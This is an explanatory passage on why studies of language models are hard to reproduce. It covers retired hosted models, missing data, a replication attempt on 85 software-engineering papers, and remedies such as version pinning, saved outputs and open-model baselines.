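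Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation between trained models, because numerical differences during training also cause some. According to research cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, these differences alone can cause about as much variation as changing the seed.

Missing data is a more basic obstacle. A company that tunes a model on customer emails can rarely publish them, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from its description. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 640 papers and found persistent gaps in what materials were available and how software and versions were documented. The problems it lists as specific to language models include unavailable training data and weights, and undocumented prompts, which affect frozen systems just as much as fine-tuned ones.

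A study of downloadable models may also depend on a hosted one. Becker and colleagues used gpt-5-mini to rewrite the training answers for an open Qwen model, and OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-mini on December 11, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the rewriting with the same model, though anyone who has the rewritten answers can still repeat the fine-tuning. Olmo's developers released the training answers that GPT-4.1 wrote for them, so that data will remain available after GPT-4.1 is shut down.

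Nobody can repeat the fine-tuning of a hosted model after its provider retires it. Fine-tuning a successor on the same data is a new experiment, because the successor starts with different factual knowledge.

### What happened when researchers tried to repeat studies

Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could run only five of the 18 studies. They repeated each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that contained 95% of the new results. No study passed on every figure, two passed on most, and three failed.

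The largest gap was in a study of translating programs from one programming language to another. The paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but in 15 new runs the figure ranged from 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper did not name the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to assemble the software that runs the translated programs. Either could have contributed to the difference.

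Requiring every figure to pass is a demanding standard. One of the two partly successful studies had 32 figures. Even if nothing had changed, each would have about a 5% chance of falling outside its range, so all 32 would pass only about 19% of the time if they were independent (0.95³²). One or two failures would therefore be normal, but the study had seven.

Most of the obstacles to reproduction had little to do with language models. Among the 18 papers that had looked complete, six had missing files, six had problems with software versions, five had faults in their code and five were affected by retired models. Publishing the weights would have solved only the problem of retired models. The sample contains no studies that relied entirely on downloadable models, so we can't tell from it how much more often those can be reproduced.

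### What pinning, saved outputs and open models can repair

Pinning a model version prevents the switch to a new model that can happen under an undated name, and it tells other researchers which version to use, but it also means giving up any improvements in newer models. Angermeir and colleagues note that OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs, but they could not test this because too few of the studies had pinned a version. Pinning does not affect batching, and it works only until the company retires the version.

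Saving every raw answer, with its date and settings, preserves the evidence for a conclusion after the model is no longer available. Sarkar asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, ranked the models by how consistently they did so, and kept 293 of the answers. These were enough to check the lists for accuracy after four of the models had become unavailable. The less consistent of two Mistral models was the more accurate. Last place in the consistency ranking is much more certain than the top two places. When Sarkar recalculated the ranking on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, the least consistent model stayed last in 99% of them, but the first two each kept their place in only 68%.

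Saved answers can't settle a question that requires a new answer from the model. Sarkar originally reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, were inaccessible. The more likely cause was a 60-second time limit in Sarkar's own program, but by then the service had withdrawn the models, so nobody could check.

Researchers who need a hosted model can also run the same test on a downloadable one as a baseline. If a later team reproduces the baseline results, its copy of the prompts, code and scoring is probably sound, and any change in the hosted model's results is more likely to come from the model or the service. But the baseline can't recover the hosted model's answers or confirm findings about that model. Angermeir and colleagues suggest such comparisons to deal with the retirement of hosted models, but they did not test whether the comparisons make studies easier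 to reproduce.

A frozen system also depends on its scaffold. The museum would have to keep a dated copy of its catalogue and search index with the weights, since a new entry can change which passages the model receives. It should also keep the prompts and control code on its own computers, because a scaffold stored only on a host's platform can disappear while the model is still available. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts and its Agent Builder tool to shut down on November 30, 2026.
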